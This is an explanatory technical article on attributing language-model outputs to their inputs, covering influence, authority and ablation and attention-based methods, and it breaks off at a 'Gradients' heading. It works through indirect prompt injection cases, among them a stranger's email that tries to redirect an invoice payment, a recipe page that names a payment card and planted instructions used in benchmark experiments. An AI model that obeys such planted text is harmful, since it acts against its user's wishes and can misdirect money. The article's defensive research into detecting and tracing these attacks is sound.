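# Which inputs shaped a language model's output: causal influence, possible influence and information exposure

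## Four questions about a model's inputs

A large language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. In most products, the company wrote some of that text, the user typed some, and software fetched the rest from web pages, databases or inboxes, whose writers may not know the product exists. Input attribution means finding out which of these pieces shaped a given output. Engineers use it to trace errors, readers use it to check whether an answer is based on the documents the model was given, and some security teams now use it to catch attacks on systems that can send email or move money.

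The word "attribution" covers several questions that are easy to confuse. Which document changed the answer? Whose text could have changed it on a different day? How much information did the model get from each party's text? Did the person behind the text have any right to decide the matter? The answers can be four different parties, as an example about an invoice will show. A *source* is a separately identifiable piece of the model's input, such as a user message or a retrieved document. A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf somebody wrote an input or an agent acts.

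### How text from several parties becomes one input

Models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a long number takes several. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) describes how a model generates text. The whole input passes through the network once, and the network produces a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampler draws one token. Software then appends that token to the sequence and runs the network again.

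Since every step yields a probability, it is possible to compute how likely the model was to produce a particular response. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, a method for tracing responses to their inputs, write this as a product over tokens. For an input x and a response R made of tokens r₁ to rₙ:

p(R | x) = p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 therefore had a probability of 0.36. Long responses have very small probabilities, so researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The *log-probability* of the three-token response is about −1.02 in natural logarithms. A fall of 2.3 in log-probability means the response has become about ten times less likely.

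A model alone only outputs text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use that text to trigger actions. The developer adds a description of the available tools to the input. The model still outputs tokens, but a fixed format lets the application distinguish an ordinary reply from a *tool call*, which is a request to run a function with stated arguments, such as a payment to a given account. The application controls whether the function runs. If it runs the function, it appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. An *agent* is a system that repeats this loop until the model produces a final reply.

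Each message in the conversation has a role: *system* for the developer's instructions, *user*, *assistant* for the model's own earlier output, and *tool* for results. On every pass, the software turns the entire history into a single string, in which only tags mark the boundaries between messages. The tags are also supposed to indicate which messages take priority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that tool outputs "should inform but not command". OpenAI trains its models to rank system instructions above developer instructions, developer instructions above user instructions, and user instructions above anything in a tool result.

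The model learns this ranking in training and can fail to follow it. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to read a model's internal representation of who is speaking, and found that text written in the style of a user's message registered mainly as user text, even inside tool tags. An investigator therefore can't tell from the structure of the conversation whose words influenced the output. Every token can be used in computing every later one.

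### Influence, possible influence, information exposure and authority

*Influence* is how much a particular output would have changed if someone had removed or altered a source. An engineer whose agent booked the wrong flight would measure influence to find which piece of text to fix. The test is to remove the source, keep everything else the same, and measure how far the log-probability of the original output falls. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) and other papers call this drop the leave-one-out score. Influence is specific to one output of one model, and often to one part of that output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score single phrases this way, using the probability of those tokens given the input and the response so far. For example, a document can determine one argument of a tool call without affecting the others.

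A source has *possible influence* on an action if some content it might have held could have changed the action, even if the source had no effect on this run. Security engineers ask about possible influence because attackers choose what they write. A public web page that had no effect on yesterday's output could still affect tomorrow's if anyone can edit it. Costa and colleagues track possible influence with labels that travel with the data, a method called label tracking. In one version, each label lists the possible writers of a document. If A, B and C may write to one document and B, C and D to another, we can tell without running the model that all four could have contributed to any text that combines the two.

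A model's output may depend on only a few of the inputs that could have influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of record-keeping for agents, points out that a step may consume ten pieces of text and depend on one. A log will show which ten the software supplied, but finding the one that mattered requires running the step again without it, or an equivalent test.

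*Information exposure* is the amount of information, in tokens or bits, that a source supplied to the model or could pass on to the output. Both amounts matter for privacy. If an agent loads a whole personnel file to look up one phone number, the exposure at the input is the whole file, even if the reply contains only ten digits. At the output, the useful measure is capacity, the most information the source could pass on. Costa and colleagues describe a design in which an isolated model reads untrusted text and may return only true or false, so at most 1 bit gets through, however long the text is. An eight-digit account number can take 100 million values, so it can carry up to about 26.6 bits. These figures don't measure harm, since a single bit can decide whether a payment goes out.

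*Authority* is whether a source or principal was entitled to decide the matter it influenced. An auditor has to determine this from what the user asked for, company policy, and who has delegated what to whom, not from experiments on the model. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, provides a general ranking by giving every instruction an authority level, but authority also depends on the matter being decided. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, describes a system that must obey an authenticated permission checker before it carries out a request. The checker's verdict reaches the model as a tool result, and the model must follow it because the system's owner delegated that decision to the checker. A document that merely claims to contain an official decision does not gain authority by also arriving as a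 tool result.

It is tempting to replace authority with something easier to judge, such as whether the action served the user's task. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, have a good example of why that falls short. A user tells a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains a line telling it to pay with the card ending in 9876. Paying by card serves the task perfectly well. Still, the choice of card belongs to the user and not to a recipe website, and Siu and colleagues count the case as a violation. (Their summary formula would actually let it through, since it excuses an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. The example seems right and the formula too generous.)

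### Paying Alice's invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice's invoice. Leaving aside the developer's standing instructions, the context holds four sources by the time the model generates the payment call:

- the user's request, 12 tokens long;
- a 40-token entry from the company directory, with Alice's account number;
- a 3,000-token document setting out the terms of business;
- a 20-token email from a stranger, asking for the payment to go to a different account.

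The payment tool needs only an account number, because the billing system already holds the amount. The agent calls the tool with the number from the directory, and Alice gets her money.

| Source | Possible influence: could it have affected the payment? | Information exposure: tokens supplied | Influence: did it shape this payment? | Authority: could it choose the payee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes | 12 | Yes, it asked for the payment and named Alice | Yes |
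| Directory entry | Yes | 40 | Yes, it supplied the account number | No |
| Terms document | Yes | 3,000 | No | No |
| Stranger's email | Yes | 20 | No | No |

All four sources were in the sequence when the model produced the call, so any of them might have changed the call if its content had been different. For example, the terms document could have contained a clause instructing the agent to hold all payments until the end of the month. A security engineer therefore has reason to ask who can edit that document. But listing all four sources doesn't explain why the money went where it did.

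An input's length is also a poor guide to its influence. The terms document supplied about 98% of the 3,072 tokens, but deleting it would not have changed the call. The example stipulates this, and on a real run someone would have to measure it. There would have been no payment without the user's request, which had the fewest tokens. Without the directory entry, the model would have had no source for the account number, and a blind guess at eight digits has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right, a log-probability of about −18.4.

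The directory entry fully determined the account number, but it had no authority over who should be paid. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly identical case, in which an agent transfers money to Alice using an account number from a banking tool. The number has to influence the transfer for the agent to complete it, but the user chose Alice as the recipient. In the hostile version, text returned by a tool changes the recipient to Mallory. Tool output influences both transfers, but the user authorized only the one to Alice.

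The stranger's email is an attempt at *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, to make it act against its user's wishes. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The attacker needs no access to the system beyond a way to get it to read the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. David C attributes the weakness to the fact that models only predict the next token and don't inherently distinguish data from instructions, and doubts that anyone will fully remove it. Not every instruction in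 outside material is an attack. A recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, and the agent should follow it. Siu and colleagues therefore reserve the term for cases where the source is unauthenticated and the resulting action also fails to serve the user's task. If the stranger's email had worked, it would have had a decisive influence on the output while still having no authority.

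### Causing an output and supporting it

Researchers use "attribution" for two different relations between a source and a statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the relation *corroborative* when the source supports the statement and *contributive* when the source caused the model to produce it. Influence, as defined above, is the contributive relation.

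A source corroborates a statement if the statement matches a passage in the source word for word, paraphrases it, or follows from it logically. This depends only on the texts, so the same sources corroborate the statement whichever model wrote it. Contribution, however, depends on the model, because another model given the same context might have drawn on a different passage.

The difference between causing a statement and supporting it is clearest when a model gets something wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a model that misinterprets a fact in its context and writes something false. A search for supporting sources may find nothing, but a search for causes should find the misread passage, which an engineer needs to see. Suppose that after the payment the agent tells the user the invoice was due within 30 days, when the terms document allows 30 days for *disputing* an invoice. The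 dispute clause caused that sentence but does not support it. An input can also support an output without causing it. If the terms document lists Alice as an approved supplier, that line is evidence in favour of paying her, although it did not affect the call.

An auditor needs to know about both relations. Wang and colleagues keep them as separate entries in an agent's records, so that a reader can see when a tool result drove a decision without justifying it. An input can also support a decision when its source has no authority to make that decision. The stranger might have been telling the truth about Alice changing banks, but still had no authority to redirect the money.

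Worledge and colleagues defined contributive attribution for training data. Tracing an output back to training data differs from input attribution because it requires estimating what a model trained without some document would have produced. Input attribution keeps the model fixed and changes only its input text.

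## Measuring influence by removing inputs

To measure influence, an investigator removes parts of the input and scores the original output again. Researchers call each removal an *ablation*. The arithmetic is simple, but the meaning of the result depends on several choices made beforehand. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide credit for a prediction among its inputs. They argue that every such method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes scores should publish those assumptions with them.

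### Choosing what to compare

The investigator first chooses which output to explain. It can be a whole response, one sentence, a tool call or a single argument of a tool call. Narrow choices usually give clearer answers. In the invoice example, one score for the whole payment call would mix the user's influence on the decision to pay with the directory's influence on the choice of account.

Scoring a phrase given the response so far can understate an input's influence. If the agent told the user the account number before it made the call, the number is already in the text the model is continuing, and the model can copy it from there even after the directory entry is removed. It's safer to score the first place where the number appears.

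Next, the investigator divides the input into sources. Treating each document as one source requires fewer ablations, but dividing documents into sentences locates a cause more precisely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences. If the goal is to find out whose text shaped the output, the boundaries should follow authorship. A web page with a comment section has at least two writers, and a single score for the page can't separate their influence. The method in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lets users exclude system prompts and templates from scoring. That makes sense for someone checking a summary against an article, but it would hide the developer's influence from an auditor.

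The third choice is what to put in place of a removed source. The simplest option is to delete its tokens and add nothing, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do. Deletion shows what the model would have done if the software had never fetched the document. An investigator can also insert a placeholder, or realistic text with different content to test whether the model used the information in the document. Without the directory entry, the agent would probably ask for an account number instead of paying. If the investigator swaps in a different number and the payment follows it, the number clearly came from the directory. Substitution also suits tool results, because deleting one can leave a tool call in the conversation without a reply.

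The last step before running anything is to choose a score. Log-probability is the usual choice, but it is not very sensitive when the output is almost certain. If removing a source lowers an output's probability from 0.999 to 0.9, the log-probability falls by only 0.1, even though the chance of getting some other output has risen a hundredfold. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), fall by 4.7. Log-odds may therefore be the better score for an agent that moves money, because they show more clearly when a source was keeping an error rare.

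To make long and short outputs comparable, Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log-probability over tokens. When there is an obvious alternative output, such as the stranger's account instead of Alice's, the investigator can measure how removing a source changes the relative probability of the two. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses this contrastive score throughout.

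### Leave-one-out, and how to make it cheaper

The most direct plan is to remove each source once. Let Q be the query, R the response, and C the context, divided into sources s₁ to sₙ. The leave-one-out score of source i is

LOO(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

A positive score means the source made the response more likely, and a negative score means it made the response less likely. Because the response already exists, the model can compute the probabilities of all its tokens in a single pass instead of generating them one at a time. Scoring n sources still takes n + 1 passes, so a context of 98 sentences takes 99.

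Liu and colleagues combine several shortcuts in AttriBoT. The first avoids repeating work that the passes share. A model's internal results for a token depend only on the tokens before it, so software can store and reuse the results for everything before the removed source. This should halve the work, and in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster. It leaves the scores unchanged, apart from rounding.

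AttriBoT can also score large units of text first, then smaller units within the highest-scoring ones. Given ten paragraphs, it might remove each in turn, keep the two with the highest scores, and score sentences only within those two. This assumes that a paragraph's score reflects the scores of its sentences. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The score for removing a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the scores for removing its sentences one by one.

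Using a smaller model for scoring reduces computation the most. The large model writes the response, and a small model from the same family scores it with and without each source. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the target, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model in the family correlated at 0.94 with the target's own, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model at 0.88. A more careful version uses the small model only to discard sources and has the large one score the rest. Keeping the ten spans that the 8-billion model ranked highest preserved 85% of the sources with unusually high scores under the 70-billion model. Together, the shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the response.

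These results come from answering questions about supplied documents, and I would not assume that they carry over to tool calls. A stand-in model's scores are evidence about the target model only to the extent that someone has compared the two on similar work. A team that runs an agent on a large model could make this comparison by scoring only a few dozen of the agent's tool calls with both models.

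*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence using a number of model evaluations that does not depend on the number of sources. It replaces deletion with an adjustable setting for each token, which controls how much attention the model can pay to that token, from full attention to none. The method computes how the output responds to small random changes in many settings at once, then uses these responses to estimate the effect of fully suppressing each token. For an error of about ε, the number of evaluations grows as √(log(1/ε)) / ε, regardless of prompt length. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better.

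The guarantee holds only if the model is *stable*, meaning roughly that the combined effects of turning many dials shrink fast enough as the number of dials in the combination grows. Measurements on the small Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with stability. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary pass.

### ContextCite and random subsets

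ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sources at a time. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of the sources, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Delete the others and compute the probability p of the original response.
3. Convert p to log-odds, which can take any value and so suit a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat, typically 32 to 256 times.
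5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present, and use its weights as the scores.

The fitted model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

where vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not. The fitting method, called LASSO, adds a penalty for large weights that pushes most of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this with a measurement: even in long contexts, only a few sources change the probability of a given statement by a factor of two or more when removed. If most weights are zero, a few ablations are enough to find the rest. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context has 98 sentences and ContextCite needs 32 ablations, a third of what leave-one-out would take. Two sentences account for nearly all of the response, and removing both has about the same effect as adding up their separate effects.

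Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news summaries. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, text similarity, and estimates from attention and gradients. Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT reaches the same accuracy as ContextCite with far less computation, but they measure accuracy against exact leave-one-out scores, which favours AttriBoT because it was built to approximate them. ContextCite measures something slightly different. Its random subsets contain half the sources on average, so its weights reflect what a source adds when much of the context is missing, whereas a leave-one-out score reflects what the source adds when the rest of the context is present.

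### Long inputs and models that return only text

Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed their method, MExGen, for long documents and for commercial models that don't provide probabilities. It scores sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again, so it can identify a single influential word without testing every word in the document. One version fits a linear model, as ContextCite does, but removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the altered inputs close to the original. It uses about five or ten model calls per unit. LIME, the older method it adapts, makes thousands of calls by default, whatever the length of the input.

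Without access to the model's probabilities, the investigator has to run the model again on each altered input and compare the new output with the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term *scalarizer* for a function that turns this comparison into a number. Some scalarizers measure how similar the two texts are, and one estimates whether the original output implies the new one.

Their own example shows a weakness of this approach. A model reads that Beyoncé was born and raised in Houston and is asked where she was born. When "and raised" is deleted, the model still answers correctly that she was born in Houston, but the score falls from 1.0 to 0.4 because the wording has changed. A better option for a tool call is to run each altered input many times and count how often the agent picks the same account. Counting can distinguish 90% from 50% with a few dozen runs, but not one in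 a thousand from one in a million.

Text comparison gives a usable ranking of the inputs, though not the same one as log-probability. BERTScore, the scalarizer closest to log-probability, produced rankings that correlated with log-probability's at 0.58 on a summarisation task and 0.47 on a question-answering task. To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and computed the area under the curve of the resulting change in output. For Llama-3-8B answering questions from text-only access, MExGen's three versions scored between 54.9 and 57.0, while the existing tool PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. PartitionSHAP scored higher than MExGen on one of eight combinations of model and dataset. MExGen's simplest version, plain leave-one-out, never scored far below the other two, so the more elaborate algorithms improved the results fairly little on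 these tasks.

### When two documents carry the same fact

Leave-one-out fails badly when sources overlap. Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability 0.05 when it has neither document A nor document B, and with probability 0.9 when it has A, B or both. Together, the documents raise the answer's log-probability by ln(0.9 / 0.05) = ln 18, or about 2.89. But removing either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero.

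Now suppose the answer needs both documents, perhaps because A names a company and B gives that company's address. The answer's probability is 0.9 with both documents and 0.05 with one or neither. Removing either document lowers the probability to 0.05, so each scores 2.89. The scores add up to 5.78, twice the effect of removing both documents.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, always divides the total exactly. Imagine adding the sources one at a time and crediting each with the change it causes when it arrives. The Shapley value is a source's average credit over all possible orders. Writing v(S) for the log-probability of the response when only the sources in S are present, the value for source i among n sources is

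φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. With two documents there are only two orders. If either document suffices, whichever arrives first gets 2.89 and the other gets nothing. If both are needed, the one that arrives second gets 2.89. Each document comes first in one order and second in the other, so both receive 1.45 in either case.

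The Shapley value therefore fixes the totals but can't tell the two situations apart, and an engineer needs to. If either document suffices, deleting a bad one changes nothing. If both are needed, deleting one is enough. *Harsanyi interactions* keep this information by giving a separate number to each source and to each combination of sources. The interaction of a pair is whatever its joint effect adds beyond the two separate effects:

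I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

| | Either document suffices | Both documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Leave-one-out, A and B | 0 and 0 | 2.89 and 2.89 |
| Shapley value, A and B | 1.45 and 1.45 | 1.45 and 1.45 |
| Effect of A alone and B alone | 2.89 and 2.89 | 0 and 0 |
| Harsanyi interaction of A with B | −2.89 | +2.89 |

A negative interaction means the sources duplicate each other, and a positive one means they work together. With two documents, a document's leave-one-out score is its effect when used alone plus the whole interaction, while its Shapley value includes only half the interaction.

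Exact Shapley values and interactions can take a lot of compute because they require the model's score for every subset of the sources. The four sources in the invoice example need only 16 passes, and an investigator with so few sources should run them all. Twenty sources would need more than a million. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which is to average over randomly chosen orders of the sources. Too few orders give poor estimates, but many orders take a lot of compute when the context is long.

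*MaxShapley* (2025), a method for sharing credit among the sources of a search engine's answer, avoids the problem by dividing credit according to how well each source supports the answer. A language model rates each source's support for each key point, and simple arithmetic turns the ratings into exact Shapley values. This takes little computation, but the values don't measure each source's causal influence on the answer.

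Interactions are easier to find if only a few of them matter, which seems to be common. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this to search for interactions in inputs of up to about 1,000 parts. In one example, a film review says "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately credit "never" and "fails" each with making the review positive, when only the combination does. SPEX represents interactions in a slightly different mathematical form from Harsanyi's, because estimating Harsanyi's directly amplifies noise.

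SPEX still needs about 20,000 model calls for an input of 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold. It uses the observation that when a large group of inputs interacts, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains a set of them to predict the model's output on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. With more calls, ProxySPEX kept improving after a linear model like ContextCite's had stopped.

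### How often a score of zero misleads

Real documents often repeat the same fact in several places. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (*One Fact, Many Places*, 2026) looked for repeated facts in a standard set of questions about long reports, filings and slides. In about a fifth of the questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the passage that the dataset's makers marked as evidence. Human reviewers found more copies, which suggests the true figure is nearer a third.

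Yuan and colleagues then hid the evidence in pages that did contain a copy of it. Four models kept 76–94% of their correct answers when the marked passage was hidden, but only 20–53% when every known copy was hidden as well. For 41–56% of the correct answers, hiding one passage made the fact look unnecessary even though the answer depended on it. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect was large in all four. ContextCite split the credit, much as the Shapley value does in the worked example. The marked passage got about a third of the score it would have had without copies, and its average rank fell from about 3 to 13.

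The remedy is to remove all copies of a fact together. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model write down the fact a passage contains, searching for other passages that might state it, checking whether each one did, and masking those that did. This closed 78% of the gap between hiding one passage and hiding every copy, although the search still missed many copies. Even if it found every copy, hiding either or both of two passages that state the same fact couldn't show which one the model read. An investigator could make the passages disagree and see which one the answer matches, but the contradiction may change how the model treats them.

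A model may also have learned the same information in training, and deleting it from the input doesn't remove that copy. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a page of software documentation that correctly supports an answer but gets a low score because the model had already learned the fact. To test this, they compared scores from models before and after training them on some of the material in the context. For Llama 3 8B, the rankings before and after training agreed only weakly for all four methods they tried, including ContextCite and AttriBoT (0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical).

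Trinh and colleagues conclude that the scores are unfaithful, which seems too harsh if the aim is to measure influence. When a model would have given the same answer without the page, the page had little influence and a low score is correct. But a low score is not a reason to discard the page, because a reader may still need it to verify the answer. Running the model with no context helps show why scores are low. If the answer remains likely, the model probably knew it already. If the answer becomes unlikely even though each source scored near zero, the sources probably duplicate one another.

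### Deleted text leaves unnatural input

An ablated input may be unlike anything the model saw in training. A drop in the output's probability could then mean that the missing text mattered, or just that the remaining text was strange. To measure how strange ablated text is, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh recorded how improbable each of 200 short film reviews was under the model and set a threshold that only the most improbable 1% exceeded. They then removed or replaced between 10% and 50% of the tokens and counted how many of the altered reviews crossed the threshold.

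In tests on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, deleting tokens pushed 20–81% of the reviews over the threshold, depending on which scoring method had picked the tokens. Replacing the tokens with placeholders pushed more than 93% over, while having a second model fill the gaps with fluent text pushed only about 1–11% over. The ranking of attribution methods also changed with the type of replacement, so a comparison that uses placeholders may partly measure which method produces the oddest text.

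These results are from 2024, for a small model whose input had scattered words missing. Removing a whole document leaves the remaining text grammatical, so it is probably less disruptive, although I know of no equivalent measurement for agents.

An investigator can reduce the distortion that placeholders cause by replacing a source with fluent text of the same kind, such as a real but irrelevant email in place of the suspicious one, or by removing only a little at a time, as MExGen does. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes leaving the model unchanged and training a small linear layer on its outputs to undo the distortion. This method is easier to apply to a classifier with a few possible outputs than to a model that writes free text.

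The easiest safeguard is to run a control. Yuan and colleagues also hid random lines covering the same area as the evidence, which changed only 4–10% of the correct answers. Hiding every copy of the evidence changed far more, so damage to the page can't explain most of the effect. The same comparison works for an agent. If deleting the directory entry lowers the log-probability of the payment by 18, and deleting 40 tokens from the terms document lowers it by 0.2, the investigator can be fairly confident that the directory entry mattered.

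### Testing the scores

One way to check influence scores is to remove the top-ranked sources together and measure how far the log-probability of the original output falls. It should fall further with good scores than with poor ones, and certainly further than when the sources are chosen at random. On one set of news articles, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that no method consistently beat random selection for the instruction-tuned model. If only one source is removed, leave-one-out does best by definition, so it is better to repeat the test with one, three and five sources removed, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do.

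Trinh and colleagues add the opposite test, which keeps only the top-ranked sources and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Running both tests shows when sources duplicate each other. For Llama 3 8B, the single passage ranked highest by a method called TokenShapley recovered 46% of the benefit of the full context on its own, but removing it reduced that benefit by only 6%, evidently because other passages held the same information.

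A stricter test is to check whether the scores predict the results of ablations that were not used to compute them. The investigator draws new random subsets of the sources, adds up the scores in each, and compares the sums with the model's actual behaviour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues check whether the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the model's behaviour does, while Kang and colleagues measure how much of the variation in behaviour the scores explain, using 10,000 new subsets for each input.

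This test can catch the interaction in the two-document example. On the log-odds scale, a linear model without ContextCite's penalty gives A and B a weight of about 2.57 each, whether either document is enough on its own or both are needed. Its predictions miss each of the four possible outcomes by about 1.3, and it explains two thirds of the variation. An investigator who sees such a poor fit should suspect an interaction and test the pair directly.

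Both kinds of test check ablations against other ablations, so they can miss an error the ablations share, such as a reaction to unnatural text. Planting a known cause avoids this problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted prompt injections into the context, some handwritten and some optimised by computer, and ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a successful injection is easy to detect because it is a single passage with a strong effect and no duplicate.

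A harder version of the test for the invoice agent would use an invented account number, which the model can't know from training. The investigator puts the number in one directory entry, confirms that the agent pays into that account, and checks that the attribution method ranks the entry highest. The investigator then puts the same number in an email as well. Leave-one-out scores for the entry and the email should now fall towards zero, but a method said to handle duplication should still identify both.

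## Estimating influence from attention, gradients and the model's own account

Repeated ablation is slow on long inputs. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran ContextCite on contexts of about 11,000 words, which took almost seven minutes per output on data-centre GPUs. That delay is acceptable when an investigator is explaining one bad payment, but not before every tool call an agent makes. Faster estimates use the attention weights a model computes as it writes, gradients computed afterwards, or the model's own account of what influenced it.

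The choice of method depends partly on how much access someone has to the model. Using attention weights or gradients requires the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Ablation with log-probabilities requires a service that can score a fixed piece of text, which many commercial services don't offer. Self-report requires only sending the model a message. Someone without access to the parameters can also run an open model over the same input and output, as Wang and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B to trace text written by GPT-5.

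### Attention weights

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a match score with every earlier token, then uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. It uses these weights to average the information stored at those positions. If a head puts a weight of 0.6 on the account number, 60% of the average comes from that position.

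An attention weight doesn't show what the model does with the information next, and later layers may not use it. The stored information also changes from layer to layer, so a full stop can come to hold information from the sentence before it. Different attention heads also have different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head concentrated on the three distances in its response, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. In the earlier ContextCite experiments, the same averaging worked well for some models and badly for others.

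Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head. The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to the source while the model writes the output, and θₕ is a coefficient for that head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there are 1,024 coefficients to learn. Training uses 2,000 example outputs. For each one, the software hides random halves of the input 32 times and records the log-odds of the output. It then adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible sources track those log-odds as closely as possible.

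Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summarisation and question answering, with 400 examples from each dataset. They removed the five top-ranked sources in one test and used the scores to predict the effects of new ablations in another. AT2 performed about as well on these tests as ContextCite's approach with 32 to 256 ablations per example. It consistently beat both averaged attention and gradients. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

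Training AT2's coefficients takes about as much computation as 64,000 passes through the model, but each later attribution takes less than half a pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per output, so AT2 uses less computation overall after roughly 2,000 outputs. AT2 therefore suits a company that monitors one model all day, but makes little sense for a single investigation. The training has to be repeated for each new model. Like ContextCite, AT2 adds up separate scores, so it misses interactions between sources.

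AttnTrace, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no training. It addresses two other problems with averaged attention. Within a passage, attention tends to collect on a few tokens, often punctuation, so averaging over every token dilutes the signal. Attention also spreads out when several passages push towards the same output. A head's weights must add up to 1, so if five planted instructions match equally well, none can receive more than a fifth. AttnTrace works as follows:

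1. Draw a random 40% of the texts in the context.
2. Run the model on those texts followed by the original output, and average the attention over all heads and output tokens.
3. Score each text by the mean of its five most-attended tokens.
4. Repeat 30 times and average the scores.

With fewer texts present, copies are less likely to compete. The published formula has a small flaw. It divides every total by 30, even though a text appears in only about 12 draws. A text that happened to appear in 15 draws would score 25% higher than one that appeared in 12, even if both received the same attention per appearance. Dividing by the number of appearances would remove that noise.

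To compare methods, Wang and colleagues planted malicious text in long contexts and examined the five passages each method ranked highest. They inserted the same instruction five times in MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, and planted five false documents for each question in HotpotQA. *Precision* is the share of the five top-ranked passages that were malicious. All figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

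| Method | MuSiQue: precision | Seconds | HotpotQA: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| Each text scored alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Model's own citations | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
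| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |

These figures show how well each method finds planted text, which is not quite the same as measuring influence. Leave-one-out did badly because the planted texts duplicated one another, so removing one changed little. Scoring each text alone did well on MuSiQue because each copy could affect the output by itself, but this method would miss two passages that affect the output only in combination.

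A removal test gives better evidence that AttnTrace finds causes. With three copies of a malicious instruction in the context, the attack succeeded 77% of the time, but 1% of the time after Wang and colleagues deleted the five passages AttnTrace ranked highest. When AttnTrace used Llama's attention to trace GPT-5's outputs, it located 92% of the malicious passages, and deleting the top five cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. Llama's attention is weaker evidence about which of two ordinary reports GPT-5 relied on, since almost any model would attend to a planted instruction.

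### Gradients

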